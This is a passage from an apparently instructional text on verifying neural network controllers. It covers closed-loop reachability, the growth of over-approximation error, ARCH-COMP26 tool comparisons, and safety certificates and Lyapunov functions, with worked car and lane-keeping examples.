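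Local proofs do carry over to a whole run in the simple case where errors in the readings cannot change any of the controller's decisions. Under the 4 m rule, with errors of up to 0.3 m, a car that starts at exactly 9.5 m makes decisions at 9.5, 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5 m, all at least 0.5 m from the threshold. No allowed error changes any of these decisions, so every run is the same as the run without errors, which stops safely at 0.5 m. This argument works because the errors affect only the readings and the controller has only two options. A controller that outputs a steering angle responds at least slightly to almost any error, and those small differences can grow from step to step.

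### Closed-loop reachability

Closed-loop reachability proves properties over time by following a set of states instead of a single run. "Closed-loop" means that the controller's output affects the state, which in turn affects the controller's next input. For a neural network controller, the method repeats four steps:

1. Start with a set that contains every allowed initial state.
2. Bound the network's outputs over this set by set propagation, as in single-input verification.
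3. Use the system's equations to compute a set that contains every state it can reach before the next decision.
4. Check this set against the requirement. If it meets the requirement, go back to the second step with the new set, until the time period ends.

If all the sets meet the requirement, so does every possible run. If one overlaps a forbidden region, this may be a false alarm, because the sets usually include states that the system can't reach.

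These extra states can multiply with each step. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane, and the controller applies a correction of u = −x/2. The next position is x + u = x/2, so the vehicle's distance from the centre halves at each step. A tool that keeps only intervals does not track how u depends on x. If x is between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the tool computes a range of −1.5 to 1.5 for x + u. This computed range grows by half at each step. After ten steps, the vehicle is within 0.001 m of the centre, but the computed range extends almost 58 m to each side.

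Keeping u as a linear function of x removes this error. With a nonlinear network, some approximation error remains at each step, and its effect depends on whether the system shrinks or enlarges deviations. Suppose each step adds an error of up to 0.1. If the system halves deviations at each step, as here, the total error never exceeds 0.2 (0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ...). If the system instead enlarges deviations by 10% per step, the error can reach 1.6 after 10 steps and 116 after 50.

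*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding et al., 2026) describes a yearly comparison of tools for this task. CROWN-Reach, from the group that built α,β-CROWN, combines that tool's linear bounds with polynomial approximations of the physics. CORA, which also competes in the single-network competition, uses a curved generalisation of zonotopes. The table counts the verdicts each tool reported in 2026.

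| Tool | Instances reported | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 23 | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 22 | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 17 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

A fourth tool, immrax, reported results for six instances, but it modeled the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. As a result, immrax found that a pendulum violated its requirement, whereas the other tools had proved it safe.

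The controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, but verifying them is difficult partly because they make many decisions in each run. In the CartPole problem, a network balancing a pole on a cart makes a decision every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in a ten-second run. CORA proved the requirement only after shrinking the range of each initial value to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent decisions make the computed sets too loose. In a spacecraft docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew out of control within the 40 seconds. No tool has proved the docking requirement for the full initial set.

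Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes helps, as it does for a single network. For a quadrotor, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour. CORA took 33 seconds, while JuliaReach succeeded only when each initial range was made a hundred times narrower.

Training can also make a controller faster to verify. The competition includes two controllers for the same robot, which must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. One learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other learned from whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

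A verdict can also depend on how much freedom the adversary has. In a problem based on ACAS X, the system tells a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations. Some tools can't follow all the choices efficiently, so the rules let them fix one strategy for the pilot. For an initial vertical speed of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the other aircraft.

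### Safety certificates and Lyapunov functions

A safety certificate avoids the build-up of error by reducing a property over any number of steps to a condition on one step. It is a function C of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- C is positive at every allowed initial state.
- C is zero or negative at every unsafe state.
- If C is positive now, it is still positive after one step, whatever the disturbance.

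Together these keep C positive forever, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

For the car, let C be the distance minus 3 while it is moving, and the distance once it has stopped. Suppose the car follows the 6 m braking rule with errors of up to 0.9 m, and is moving with C positive, so it is more than 3 m away. If it brakes, it stops before the obstacle. If it drives on, the reading was at least 6 m, so the true distance was at least 5.1 m and is at least 3.1 m after the step. C stays positive in both cases. This proves that the car stops safely from every start beyond 3 m, not just from 8.5 m, and for every sequence of errors. The same reasoning shows that the braking threshold must be more than 5 m plus the largest possible error.

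A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target, not just that it stays safe. The function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in a chosen region, and it falls at every step. For the lane-keeping vehicle, V(x) = |x| works because each step halves |x|. The region must also be one that the system can't leave, such as the set of states where V is below some limit.

For realistic systems, both C and V are often neural networks. Checking the one-step condition then means verifying a property of one large network that contains the controller, the system's equations and the certificate. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN can do this by branch and bound. Two competition benchmarks include such problems, LSNC-ReLU for Lyapunov functions and cersyve for safety certificates.

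These questions are harder than local robustness because the condition must hold for every state in the input region, not just near one input. The quadrotor problem that Zhou and colleagues solved with clipping was a stability question of this kind. Lyapunov conditions are also hard to verify close to the target, where V decreases so little that even a slightly loose bound is inconclusive. Verifiers therefore usually exclude a small area around the target, so the proof shows only that the system reaches that area.

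A failed certificate does not show that the system is unsafe. With the 4 m rule and errors of up to 0.3 m, the certificate above fails because a car at 4.5 m drives on to 2.5 m and can no longer stop in time. But a car that starts at 9.5 m is never at 4.5 m and always stops safely. To prove that, the certificate would have to exclude the distances this car never reaches.
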